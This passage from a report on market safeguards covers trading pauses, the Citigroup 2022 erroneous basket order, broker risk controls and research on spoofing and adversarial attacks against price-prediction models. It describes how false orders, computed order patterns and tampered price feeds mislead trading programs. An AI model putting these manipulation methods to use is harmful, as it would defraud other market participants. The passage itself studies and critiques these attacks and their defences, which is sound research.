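The two economists also report that four factors perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those whose trading paused and those whose trading did not. But a regression with four factors can fit 20 cases well partly by luck.

### Did the pauses help?

Arbitrageurs normally keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. On 24 August they often couldn't. Trading in some of the shares had not opened or had paused, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what a fund was worth or sell those shares to protect themselves. When trading in the fund itself paused, they couldn't buy it either.

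Most of the pauses also delayed a recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that SEC staff found 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows.

The reopening rules made the delays worse. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds, limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC staff's finding that these auctions left many orders unfilled. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $90 but its own price has fallen to $70. If the auction limit and the band together let the price rise 10% after each pause, it can reach $77 after the first pause, $84.70 after the second and $90 after the third. That takes at least 15 minutes, even if many buyers were willing to pay $90 from the start.

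Late openings and pauses in the underlying shares cannot fully explain why funds fell below their proper value. Nadig points out that QQQ, which holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, fell about as far below its proper value as a fund that tracks the S&P 500, even though Nasdaq opened those shares on time. The bands may also have saved some investors from selling at even lower prices, but nobody can observe what would have happened that morning without them. The evidence against the reopening rules is stronger than the evidence against the bands.

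The exchanges changed the reopening rules first. In 2015, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes if the listing exchange had not reopened it. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), other exchanges must wait for the listing exchange unless it has a technical fault. If the reopening auction fails, the listing exchange extends the pause and widens the range of allowed prices, repeating this every five minutes, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. Pauses can now last longer, but the reopening price should be closer to what buyers and sellers want.

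The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent and ended the doubling of its price bands before 9:45 each morning. More than 21% of all pauses and approaches to a pause had come in the five minutes after the bands narrowed. On past data, keeping the bands narrow from the opening would have raised the number of ordinary shares reaching a limit in the first 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected fewer in practice, because traders would adjust their orders to the narrower bands.

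To support making the price bands permanent, the SEC cited studies that found fewer clusters of cancelled trades and less short-lived volatility under them. Another study had found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller shares, though it covered a period when the system sometimes started the day with a bad reference price. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold, and became permanent in 2022.

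### Do halts attract prices?

An approaching halt could speed up the fall it is meant to stop. A seller who sees that a halt is near may sell at once to avoid getting stuck. In the feedback formula, β then rises as the price approaches the threshold. Researchers call this the magnet effect, and the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a 1994 model. However, buyers may step in near the threshold and slow the fall, because they know that a halt will soon give them time to think.

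In a 2003 study, David Cho and colleagues looked for a magnet effect on Taiwan's stock exchange, where shares could trade at their daily price limits but not beyond them. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash.

The best-known example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The TRADE reports that trading stopped on the first day. The market closed early again three days later, and the regulator then dropped the rule. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so sellers had good reason to hurry once trading resumed after a halt. But weak manufacturing figures had also come out on the first day, so some of the selling would have happened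 anyway.

The SEC cites analyses showing that when a price reaches a limit of the US bands, it moves away within five seconds more than 90% of the time, without a pause. This doesn't show whether the limit caused the price to move toward it. A strong magnet effect seems less likely than it was in China, because the US bands move with the price and a seller caught by a pause may have to wait only a few minutes.

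### Limits inside trading firms

Because exchanges can only react to orders they have received, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Their automatic controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit limits or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must generally control these checks itself, so a client cannot switch them off to trade faster.

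The EU's RTS 6, a set of technical standards for algorithmic trading, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Firms must test a trading program before first using it and before any substantial update, and the tests must cover stressed markets. Each order must fall within limits on price, value and volume, and firms must limit how many messages their programs send. Staff must monitor trading in real time. Firms must also have a kill switch that immediately cancels all their unfilled orders.

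### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain what went wrong. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.

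The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

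A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click. A last window showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders then went to an execution algorithm that was supposed to spread the sale over the rest of the day.

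| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they left the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

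The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries in about 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the start of the sale, an index of European shares excluding Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the sale coincided with the fall, and the 4% includes any decline before 8:56, when the trader sent the order. But several national indices dropped sharply and recovered within minutes, as one would expect after a large mistaken sale on a quiet morning.

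Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, but the controls that relied on staff to notice problems failed. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were phoning other desks to ask why the market was falling. The trader found the error at 9:07 after noticing an unexpected position in a separate risk system, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. Another monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes later.

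The bank could have stopped the whole basket with a hard limit on the basket's total value. Its New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. A $4 billion limit could be low enough, because a basket of that size spread evenly over the rest of the trading day would have sold only about $120 million in the first 14 minutes, far less than the $1.4 billion of sales that accompanied a 4% fall.

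Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The bank had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets were volatile in March 2020 and never reviewed it. On 2 May this control suspended only eight orders. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing each system separately, without following an order from one system to the next. It had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018.

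Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks the bank had added the $4 billion limit in London, cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

### What the rules mean for programs that learn

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 mentions machine learning. The FCA notice's definition of algorithmic trading covers any program that sets an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement, so it includes learned policies as well as hand-written rules. Hard limits also apply regardless of how a program reached its decision, so a $4 billion cap would stop a basket above that size whether it came from a neural network or a trader's typing error.

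The testing rules fit learned programs less well. The Dutch regulator found in 2022 that firms regularly updated the weights in their price predictors. RTS 6 requires new tests before a substantial update, but its wording does not make clear whether slightly changing thousands of weights, without rewriting any code, counts as one. The regulator has studied the risks of such programs, but its studies are not binding.

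Order limits also do little to protect a program that someone has manipulated into sending orders of normal size. Timber Hill's program in Oslo lost money through trades far too small for a cap on order value to block. A limit on losses might have stopped the program, but only after the manipulation had worked many times.

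## Spoofing in a simulated market: traders who read the order book and traders who ignore it

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) of the University of Michigan studied spoofing in a simulated market where some traders used the order book to set their prices and others ignored it. A longer paper with the same main title, by Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), gave fuller results and tested several defences. False orders could directly mislead only the traders who read the book, but in most versions of the market some traders still did better by reading it.

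### The artificial market

Traders buy and sell a single security over 10,000 time steps. The security has an underlying value that starts at 100,000 and changes at every step:

rₜ = 0.05 × 100,000 + 0.95 × rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here r is the value and u is a random shock. Each step closes 5% of the gap between the value and 100,000.

When trading ends, each unit a trader owns is worth the final value plus a private value, an extra amount that applies only to that trader. Private values give the traders a reason to trade. They can be negative, and each additional unit is worth less to a trader than the one before. If one trader values a unit at 1,500 above the final value and another values it at 1,000 below, a sale from the second to the first creates a gain of 2,500, and the price determines how they split it. The researchers measured the market's efficiency by adding up these gains. The maximum possible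 total averaged 18,389 in a market of 28 traders and 43,526 in a market of 65.

Each trader enters the market at random times, on average once every 200 steps. It observes the current value with some random error, cancels its previous order and sends a new one to buy or sell a single unit, with the side chosen at random. The experiments covered 18 versions of the market, one for each combination of three shock sizes, three error sizes and two numbers of traders.

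All the traders know how the underlying value behaves. A shock to this value loses half its effect within 14 steps, so until the last hundred steps or so, a trader's best estimate of the final value is close to 100,000, whatever it has just observed. This gives prices a strong anchor, which many real shares lack.

### How the two kinds of trader set a price

Zero intelligence (ZI) traders start from their own valuation and demand a random profit. Suppose a ZI trader expects a final value of 100,000 and has a private value of 300 for one more unit. It draws a profit of 400 from a range of 0 to 1,000, so it bids 100,300 − 400 = 99,900. Some versions buy at once if the best sell offer gives them at least 80% of the profit they drew, which here means an offer at 99,980 or less. Such a trader uses only the best price in the book, where the spoofer never places orders.

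Heuristic belief learning (HBL) traders have the same kind of valuation, but they also use recent orders to estimate the chance that a price will be accepted. For a buyer considering a bid at price P, the estimate is

f(P) = (T + A) / (T + A + R)

T is the number of buy orders at P or lower that traded, A is the number of sell orders at P or lower, and R is the number of buy orders at P or higher that failed. A bid at P would probably have succeeded if a lower bid did, and failed if a higher bid did. The trader then chooses the price P that maximizes its expected gain, (valuation − P) × f(P).

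The trader's memory goes back only two to eight trades, depending on the version. An order that has waited 200 steps without trading counts as one failure, and one that has waited less time counts as a fraction of a failure.

The table shows an invented example that uses prices with fewer digits. One more unit is worth 104 to the buyer, and the best bid in the book is 99.

| Bid | T + A | R | Estimated chance | Expected gain | R with the false order | Estimated chance | Expected gain |
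|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 4.50 | 11 | 21% | 1.29 |
| 99 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 3.75 | 1 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 |

Without the spoofer, the buyer bids 98. The spoofer places a false order to buy 200 units at 98, just behind the best bid. After ten steps, each of those units counts as 10/200 of a failure (assuming the program counts units separately), so the order adds ten failures at 98. A bid of 98 now seems to have almost no chance of trading, so the buyer bids 100. If 100 becomes the best bid, the spoofer moves the false order up to 99, and soon a bid of 99 also seems to have no chance.

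The false order also affects sellers. Their version of the formula counts every recent buy order at or above a price as a sign that a sale at that price would succeed. With 200 false buy orders at 98, a seller estimates a nearly 100% chance of selling at 98, so the seller has little reason to offer a unit at 97.

### Who gained and who lost

From step 1,000, the spoofer kept an order to buy 200 units one tick below the best bid. Genuine orders on each side of the book totalled on average only 12 units with 28 traders and 30 units with 65. The false order therefore made up about 90% of the buy side, a far larger share than Sarao's layered orders had of the sell side on 6 May 2010. The simulated spoofer also reacted instantly, and the other traders' orders were too small to reach its order, so it didn't face the risk of an unwanted fill, which is the main limit on a real spoofer.

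The researchers ran each mix of traders 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without. In each pair of runs, the traders arrived at the same moments with the same private values, so any difference came from the false orders. Spoofing raised prices in every version of the market that included HBL traders. In the 28-trader market, the average rise was apparently no more than about 0.04% of the price, since Wang and Wellman plotted it on a scale that ends at 40. The anchor at 100,000 probably helped keep the rise small.

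The mix of traders affected how long the rise lasted. The price difference tended to keep growing when most were HBL traders, because they counted each other's higher bids as further evidence of demand, but it faded when most were ZI traders, who kept pricing from their own valuations. In the feedback formula, more HBL traders meant a stronger response to a price change. Even so, the HBL traders reacted mildly, and none of these runs produced anything like a flash crash. The model has no stop orders or forced sales, and ZI traders don't leave the market when prices move too fast.

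In the 28-trader market, HBL traders as a group lost an average of 184 because of the false orders, while ZI traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the HBL group lost 238 and the ZI group gained 40. The ZI traders gained because some of them could sell to HBL traders who were overpaying. The losses were larger than the gains, so the false orders made the market less efficient.

In a test of how much a spoofer could earn, the spoofer bought one unit below 100,000, posted false orders for 1,000 steps and then sold the unit above 100,000. With 28 traders in the market, it earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for making the same trades 1,000 steps apart without false orders. With 65 traders, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. Most of the profit therefore came from buying low and selling high in a market that always returns to the same value. The false orders added about 2% with 28 traders and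 9% with 65.

Gu, Wellman and colleagues (2024) tested two new spoofing strategies in simulated markets with high and low liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price. In the more liquid markets, spoofing was much less profitable and harmed other traders less. This agrees with the earlier result that false orders moved the price less with 65 traders than with 28. It also suggests that false orders are most dangerous when depth has already shrunk, as it had on the afternoon of the 2010 crash.

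### Why traders keep reading the book

In the paired runs, traders could not change their strategies when a spoofer appeared. The researchers therefore also looked for Nash equilibria, mixes of strategies in which no trader can do better by being the only one to switch. Traders could choose among seven versions of ZI and four of HBL. Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers approximated the markets of 28 and 65 traders with games of four and five players.

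These are some of the results for 65 traders. A cell with two numbers gives the range across several equilibria.

| Shocks to the value | Errors in observing it | HBL share without a spoofer | HBL share with a spoofer | Total gains without a spoofer | Total gains with a spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
| Low | High | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
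| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| High | Low | 37% | 0–29% | 42,455 | 39,502–41,815 |
| High | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

Without a spoofer, HBL traders appeared in at least one equilibrium in 16 of the 18 versions of the market. With a spoofer, that number fell to 14, and the share of HBL traders usually fell too.

The traders kept reading the book because they lost little when it misled them. A loss of 184 or 238, divided among all the HBL traders in a market, comes to roughly 1% of an average trader's gains. The book was often worth more than that, since it showed them which prices others were likely to accept. Those who still read the book probably also lose less as others switch to ZI, because fewer traders are left to reinforce the false signal.

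HBL was more popular when shocks were small and when observation errors were large. Wang and colleagues explain that past orders are a better guide to future prices when shocks are small, and that traders learn little from their own observations when errors are large. The first explanation is plausible, but the second seems incomplete. A trader's own observations hardly change its estimate of the final value until near the end of the run, so their accuracy should matter little before then.

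Where HBL traders remained, spoofing usually reduced total gains by about 1% or less, and in the 65-trader market with low shocks and high errors, gains rose slightly. Where spoofing drove out all the HBL traders, total gains in the 65-trader markets fell by 5% to 7%. In this model, spoofing does the most damage when it makes traders stop using the order book. Part of that larger loss comes from the versions of ZI that replaced HBL, which required a profit of at least 250 per trade and so missed many worthwhile trades. When traders could not choose HBL in the market with low shocks and low errors, the 65 traders gained 42,938 in one equilibrium and 40,779 in another, depending on which version of ZI they used.

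### Hiding the best prices

An exchange could make spoofing harder by hiding the K best price levels on each side of the order book while still reporting every trade immediately. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed this in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), and the 2021 paper includes an extended version of the work.

In the order book from the start of this report, the best bid is $99.99 and the best offer is $100.01. With K = 1, traders see only the bids from $99.98 downwards and the offers from $100.02 upwards. A spoofer who wants to stay one cent behind the best visible bid has to use $99.97, two cents below the real best bid. The spoofer also can't see how many genuine orders are between the false order and the next seller, so an unwanted fill becomes more likely. But the hidden orders are also the ones from which honest traders could learn most about the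 current price.

The researchers tested this trade-off with 64 traders and one additional trader who could choose whether to spoof. Each cell in the table gives the probability of spoofing in equilibrium, followed by the 64 traders' total gains, taken as the midpoint of the published confidence interval.

| Price levels hidden on each side | Low shocks, high errors | Medium shocks, medium errors | High shocks, low errors |
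|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%; 41,793 | 100%; 41,753–41,777 | 100%; 41,710 |
| 1 | 0%; 41,948 | 0–71%; 41,890–42,033 | 0–100%; 41,192–41,593 |
| 2 | 0%; 41,894 | 90%; 41,823 | 100%; 41,211 |
| 4 | 0–8%; 41,664–41,672 | 0–62%; 38,917–41,769 | 0%; 39,680 |

Hiding one level worked best in the first two markets, where it often ended spoofing and raised total gains by less than 1%. In the market with high shocks, hiding one level made traders worse off because orders were out of date by the time traders could see them. Hiding four levels ended spoofing there only because traders stopped using the book. Total gains fell by about 5%, so an exchange that hid too much could do more harm than the spoofer.

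A spoofer might get around the cloak by probing, which means sending small buy orders at rising prices until one pushes a hidden bid into view, then placing the false order behind that bid. In the simulations, probing was profitable only if the spoofer made several attempts at each time step, and more attempts led to more unwanted purchases. Small changes in the settings also made the profit fluctuate sharply. Wang and colleagues conclude that spoofers could not easily circumvent the cloak, which is reasonable for the probing methods they tried, though a real spoofer could try others.

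The bigger practical problem is that the model has only one exchange. US exchanges need one another's best prices because they normally may not fill orders at worse ones. Cloaking those prices would require new rules that let exchanges share them without showing them to traders.

### Ignoring the price level where false orders stand

Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange. Wang and colleagues changed the HBL formula to leave out all orders at the second-best price on each side, where the spoofer usually placed its false order. When there was no spoofer, HBL traders lost little from this change, because the most useful information was in the best prices.

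Ignoring the second price level worked well in the market with low shocks and high errors. When all 64 traders used HBL with a memory of five trades and read the whole order book, they gained about 42,100 in total without a spoofer and 41,700 with one. When they all ignored the second price level, they gained about 42,100 even with a spoofer. But everyone reading the whole book was also an equilibrium, so traders might not have adopted the safer formula. A trader who switched alone would still have faced prices distorted by the others' mistakes.

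A spoofer can respond by moving the false order to another level. The researchers found that orders behind the second-best or third-best bid moved the price less and earned the spoofer less, as one would expect from Sarao's record. So the defence would still reduce the spoofer's profit, but the test favoured it because the researchers knew which level to ignore, which a real trader would have to guess.

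In a second change, HBL traders bid somewhat higher, or asked somewhat less, than the formula recommended. This raised their gains with or without a spoofer, mainly because they completed more trades, but it did not stop false orders from misleading them. Traders who combined the two changes earned more than standard HBL traders and lost little to spoofing.

### How much HBL learns

By this report's definitions, HBL is a fixed-rule trader that reads the order book. Despite having "learning" in its name and updating its estimates as new orders arrive, it uses a hand-written formula that stays the same however much money the trader loses. The experiments therefore compare traders who use the order book with traders who don't, rather than learned policies with fixed rules.

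The Dutch regulator studied price predictors that firms had fitted to past data, whereas HBL counts a few kinds of order over at most eight trades. A fitted predictor might learn that an order for 200 units just behind the best bid is likely to be withdrawn, but HBL cannot. To make HBL ignore such orders, the researchers had to rewrite its formula, much as Timber Hill had to rewrite its rule in Oslo.

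Wang and colleagues describe spoofing as a variant of adversarial perturbation attacks on machine learning. Like a real attacker, the simulated spoofer cannot edit an HBL trader's counts directly and has to influence them by placing and cancelling orders. But its method was very simple. It kept one large order in the same position relative to the best bid and did not calculate which orders would mislead the traders most.

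## Computed false orders against price-prediction models

An attacker who has a copy of a price-prediction model can calculate which false orders would cause the largest errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) applies this attack to three kinds of model trained on Nasdaq order books. For two of the three shares studied, false orders amounting to less than 1% of the book made the models wrong far more often. The linear model was more robust than a neural network in most comparisons. But none of the models predicted prices well even without false orders, and later work suggests that the format of a model's input can matter more than the type of model.

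### Predicting from a single average

The researchers used data from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, with a snapshot of the order book every hundredth of a second. They kept only the first hour of each trading day, which is the busiest. For each share they trained the models on 16 days and tested them on the next four.

They reduced each snapshot to one number, the size-weighted average price (SWA):

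SWA = sum of (price × size) / sum of sizes

Both sums cover the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices. The invented order book used earlier has only three prices on each side, but the calculation is the same. Its buy orders are worth $99,977 and its sell orders $100,023, so the average across its 2,000 shares is $200,000 / 2,000, or $100.00. The false order to sell 4,000 shares at $100.03 adds $400,120 to the value and raises the average to $600,120 / 6,000, or $100.02.

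Extra sell orders therefore raise the SWA, because their prices are above it, and extra buy orders lower it. The same false order cut the order imbalance from zero to −0.67, which many programs treat as a sign that the price will fall. A model whose only input is the SWA receives a price two cents higher. Whether it predicts a further rise or a fall depends on the patterns it learned in training.

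An order also moves the SWA more the further it is from the best price. In the invented order book, a share offered at $100.03 raises the average three times as much as one offered at $100.01. This helps an attacker, because distant orders are the least likely to fill. Real traders seem to respond more to nearby orders, since Sarao earned more per contract when his false orders were near the best price. A firm could give distant orders less weight, but it would lose some information.

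Each model received one minute of averages (6,000 numbers) and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the boundaries between these outcomes so that each occurred about a third of the time, which means random guessing would score 33.3%.

For each possible answer, the linear model multiplies each of the 6,000 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The multilayer network has four layers of 8,000 units between the numbers and the answer, and uses about 240 million weights, compared with the linear model's 18,000. The third model, an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, goes through the minute in order and carries forward a summary of what came before.

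### Orders computed to cause one wrong prediction

In the first test, the attacker looks for the set of orders, a, that makes

L(f(SWA(x + δ)), y)

as large as possible, as long as C(a) is no more than $100,000. Here x is the recorded order book, f is the model and y is what the price really did. L, the loss, is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. C is the money the attacker would need if every order filled. The change that the orders make to the book is δ, which differs from a because an order stays in the book after the attacker places it. If anything trades at its price, the researchers treat it as filled and remove it.

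The attacker can only add orders, and only in whole shares. A computer calculates how slightly larger orders at each price and moment would change the model's prediction error, adjusts the orders, and repeats this until the prediction is wrong or the attacker's money runs out.

Computed false orders work much better than random ones because their effects on the model's score add up instead of mostly cancelling out. Suppose a linear model has 6,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and somebody changes every input by a tiny amount e. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 6,000e. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by about √6,000 × e, or 77e. A trader has less freedom than this because one order affects many later snapshots, but computed orders still reinforce each other more than random ones do.

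These are the results for Ford. The random orders had budgets of more than $2 million.

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average capital for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 points | −18.0 points | $26,808 |
| Multilayer network | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 points | −14.6 points | $10,340 |

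Under attack, the multilayer network was right only 7% of the time. It could do so much worse than guessing only because the attacker knew the right answer and steered the model away from it. The results for General Electric were similar, with losses of 16.9, 27.0 and 15.1 points.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude from the random orders that the models are robust to noise, which seems too generous. On Ford, the multilayer network was 3.2 points more accurate than guessing, and the random orders lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. On General Electric, they eliminated the LSTM's advantage over guessing and nearly all of the multilayer network's. Random changes can hardly push accuracy below a third, because they also correct some wrong answers. Many predictions can therefore change while accuracy falls only slightly.

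The computed orders did much less damage on Nvidia, where the losses were 5.2, 8.1 and 1.6 points. A share in Nvidia cost about $180 at the time and a share in Ford about $9, so $100,000 covered roughly 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia's trading volume was also about a fifth of Ford's. The attacker could therefore change the average only in coarse steps, and rounding a computed order for a third of a share to a whole number can ruin the effect. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that predictions for expensive, less traded shares are harder to attack, at least for models that use the SWA. If they are right, a share split would presumably make an attack easier.

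### One pattern for many occasions

To carry out the first attack in a real market, an attacker would need to know the model, a minute of market data in advance and the price ten seconds after that. Anyone who knew the future price could trade on it without attacking the model.

The second test therefore gives the attacker much less information. The researchers computed a single sequence of orders that pushed a model towards a chosen answer on as many past examples as possible. This is called a universal perturbation, because the attacker can prepare it once and use it on new data. They added it unchanged to minutes from the test days, and also tried it on models they had not computed it for. The table shows how often it fooled each model on Ford data.

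| Model under attack | Pattern computed on the linear model | Pattern computed on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multilayer network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These percentages cover only inputs that the model had classified correctly and whose correct class was not the attacker's target. Because the model's accuracy was around 36%, those inputs are probably about a quarter of the total.

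The LSTM lost the least accuracy in the first test but was the easiest to fool in the second. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. The attacker uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would change the loss, to find a damaging change. If the loss is nearly flat around an input, the attacker gets no guidance, even though a somewhat larger change might flip the prediction. The multilayer network's gradients are more useful, so the attacker can find a damaging pattern there and then use it on the LSTM. The explanation is plausible, although the two tests also differ in other ways. In the first, the attacker tailored orders to each input and any wrong prediction counted as a success. In the second, the attacker used one pattern and aimed for a particular prediction. A firm that tested an LSTM only with attacks computed on that same LSTM could badly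 overrate its robustness.

The linear model was hard to fool even with a pattern of false orders computed against it, which is the best evidence in the study that a simpler model is safer.

The patterns are simple enough for a person to interpret. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker adds sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, so the SWA goes up, down and up again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this in one place as fake downward momentum and in another as a way to make the model expect mean reversion (the return of a price to its average after a swing). The second description fits better, because the last sell orders raise the SWA just before the model predicts a fall.

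One such pattern fooled a model on 157 of 341 eligible inputs, with orders equal to 3.8% of the shares in the book. When the researchers penalised large orders in the calculation, the orders shrank to 0.9% of the shares and still fooled the model on 123 inputs. By comparison, Sarao's layered orders made up 20% to 29% of the visible sell side on the day of the 2010 crash. Surveillance for unusually large orders would probably miss the computed ones.

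In one example from the first test, the orders were concentrated at the outer price levels, which Goldblum and colleagues think resembles spoofing. A simpler explanation is that distant orders move the average most under the SWA formula.

### What the replayed market leaves out

The best of these models was right only 37% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable predictors typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, which means low accuracy alone does not make the test unrealistic. But it does make the models hard to compare. With a standard error of about half a percentage point, the neural networks were not clearly better than the linear model on every share, and on General Electric the linear model beat the LSTM.

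The test also uses historical data, so other traders do not react to the false orders. In a real market, some might cancel their own orders, follow the false ones or trade against them. The average attack cost of less than $1 assumes no such reactions and excludes fees. The models did not trade, so the results do not show that an attacker could make money. *Deep limit order book forecasting*, a study of Nasdaq shares, found that even accurate forecasts do not necessarily give signals that a trader can act on. A wrong forecast may also lead to no trade.

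All three models had learned from the same days of data and received the same single average, which makes the transfer between them less impressive. The trading firms that the Dutch regulator studied used hundreds or thousands of inputs and updated their models regularly. The researchers also lined up the pattern with the minute that the model was using. A real program would probably make new forecasts continually as its window moved forward, so the pattern would fit only briefly.

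Like the more complex models, the linear model learned its weights from data. The study therefore compares simple and complex learned models, and gives no evidence on whether either is safer than a hand-written rule.

### Altering the price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) attacked more accurate predictors by altering prices on their way to the trading program instead of placing orders. Their attacker, a hacker or a dishonest broker, needs control of the data feed but can change any recent price in it without risking an unwanted fill.

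The three targets were a multilayer network, a recurrent LSTM network, and a convolutional network, which detects the same short patterns throughout its input. Each received features calculated from 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether the share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their accuracy was about 66% to 68% on test data with equal numbers of rises and falls.

The researchers computed one pattern for each share and model from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018. Each pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, or a few cents on a $141 share. With these patterns, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. This figure is not comparable with the 36% or 40% for Ford, because it includes the cases, presumably about half, in which the model would have predicted a rise anyway.

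Random changes of the same size hardly affected the share of predicted rises, but in a further test they apparently flipped 16% to 18% of the individual predictions, in both directions. Goldblum and colleagues did not report the share of individual predictions that their random orders flipped, which would have shown how many changes the accuracy figures did not reflect.

A pattern computed on one network worked almost equally well on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% on IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because the networks shared the code that turned prices into inputs. They warn that a compromised broker could mislead many traders who use the same open-source program. The patterns generally became less effective over the following weeks and did worst in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply. Making the networks predict a rise was harder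 after prices had plunged.

They also argue that order-book attacks work only on thinly traded shares, because the order book of a busy share changes before the attacker has finished. In the Nasdaq test, however, the share with the lowest trading volume was the hardest to attack. That test could not resolve the question, because nothing in the replayed market reacted to the orders.

The study then tests several defences, giving the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the exact pattern. One detector, which compared each input with similar examples, failed to find the altered data. A neural network found more of it but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over time.

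Retraining the predictor on altered examples labeled with the correct answers weakened the attack but made the predictor much less accurate on unaltered data. When such examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of predicted rises under attack fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over a coin toss.

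The researchers' simplest suggestion is to buy data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. This could be expensive, and untampered feeds also differ because of delays and errors. Comparing feeds would catch a tampered one but not false orders, because those are in the exchange's order book and every broker would report them.

### Computed orders against a hand-written rule

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) tested an attacker against a fixed-rule market maker in a simulated market. The market maker adds up all the waiting orders on each side of the book. If there is more to buy than to sell, it raises its bid and ask prices by 10%, and if there is less, it lowers them by 10%. The size of the difference does not matter, so when the two sides are close, one small order can change which way the prices move. Timber Hill's program in Oslo had a similar flaw.

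The attacker does not know this rule, so it fits a logistic regression that predicts the next price move from the order book, and uses the regression to decide where to place orders. Each order is for one unit, while 16 to 19 units typically wait at each of the best few prices. For comparison, Miot ran the market with a trader who placed equally small orders at random.

Across 5,000 simulations of each set-up, the market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level with the attacker and to 71% with the random trader. So almost any small orders hurt this rule, and computing the orders added only four percentage points to the damage. The median profit fell much less, to 92% and 95%, which means a minority of very profitable runs accounted for most of the drop in the average.

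The attacker did not profit either, losing about 50,000 on average (the market maker's normal profit was 177,000). The market's 40 ordinary investors benefited. Miot acknowledges that a profitable version of the attack would need more work.

The simulation shows that computed orders can harm a trader whose rule the attacker has never seen, even one that does not use machine learning. Miot did not include a learned market maker, so the simulation does not show whether one would have done better. The trader's rule is also unusually crude, since few real market makers would move their prices by 10% because one side of the book was slightly larger.

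### The same order book in a different format

Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, found that a price-prediction model can fail because of how its input represents the order book. They tested four models on ten days of data for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange. The models used the most common format, a ranked list of the ten best prices with orders on each side and the number of shares at each price. The list omits prices without orders.

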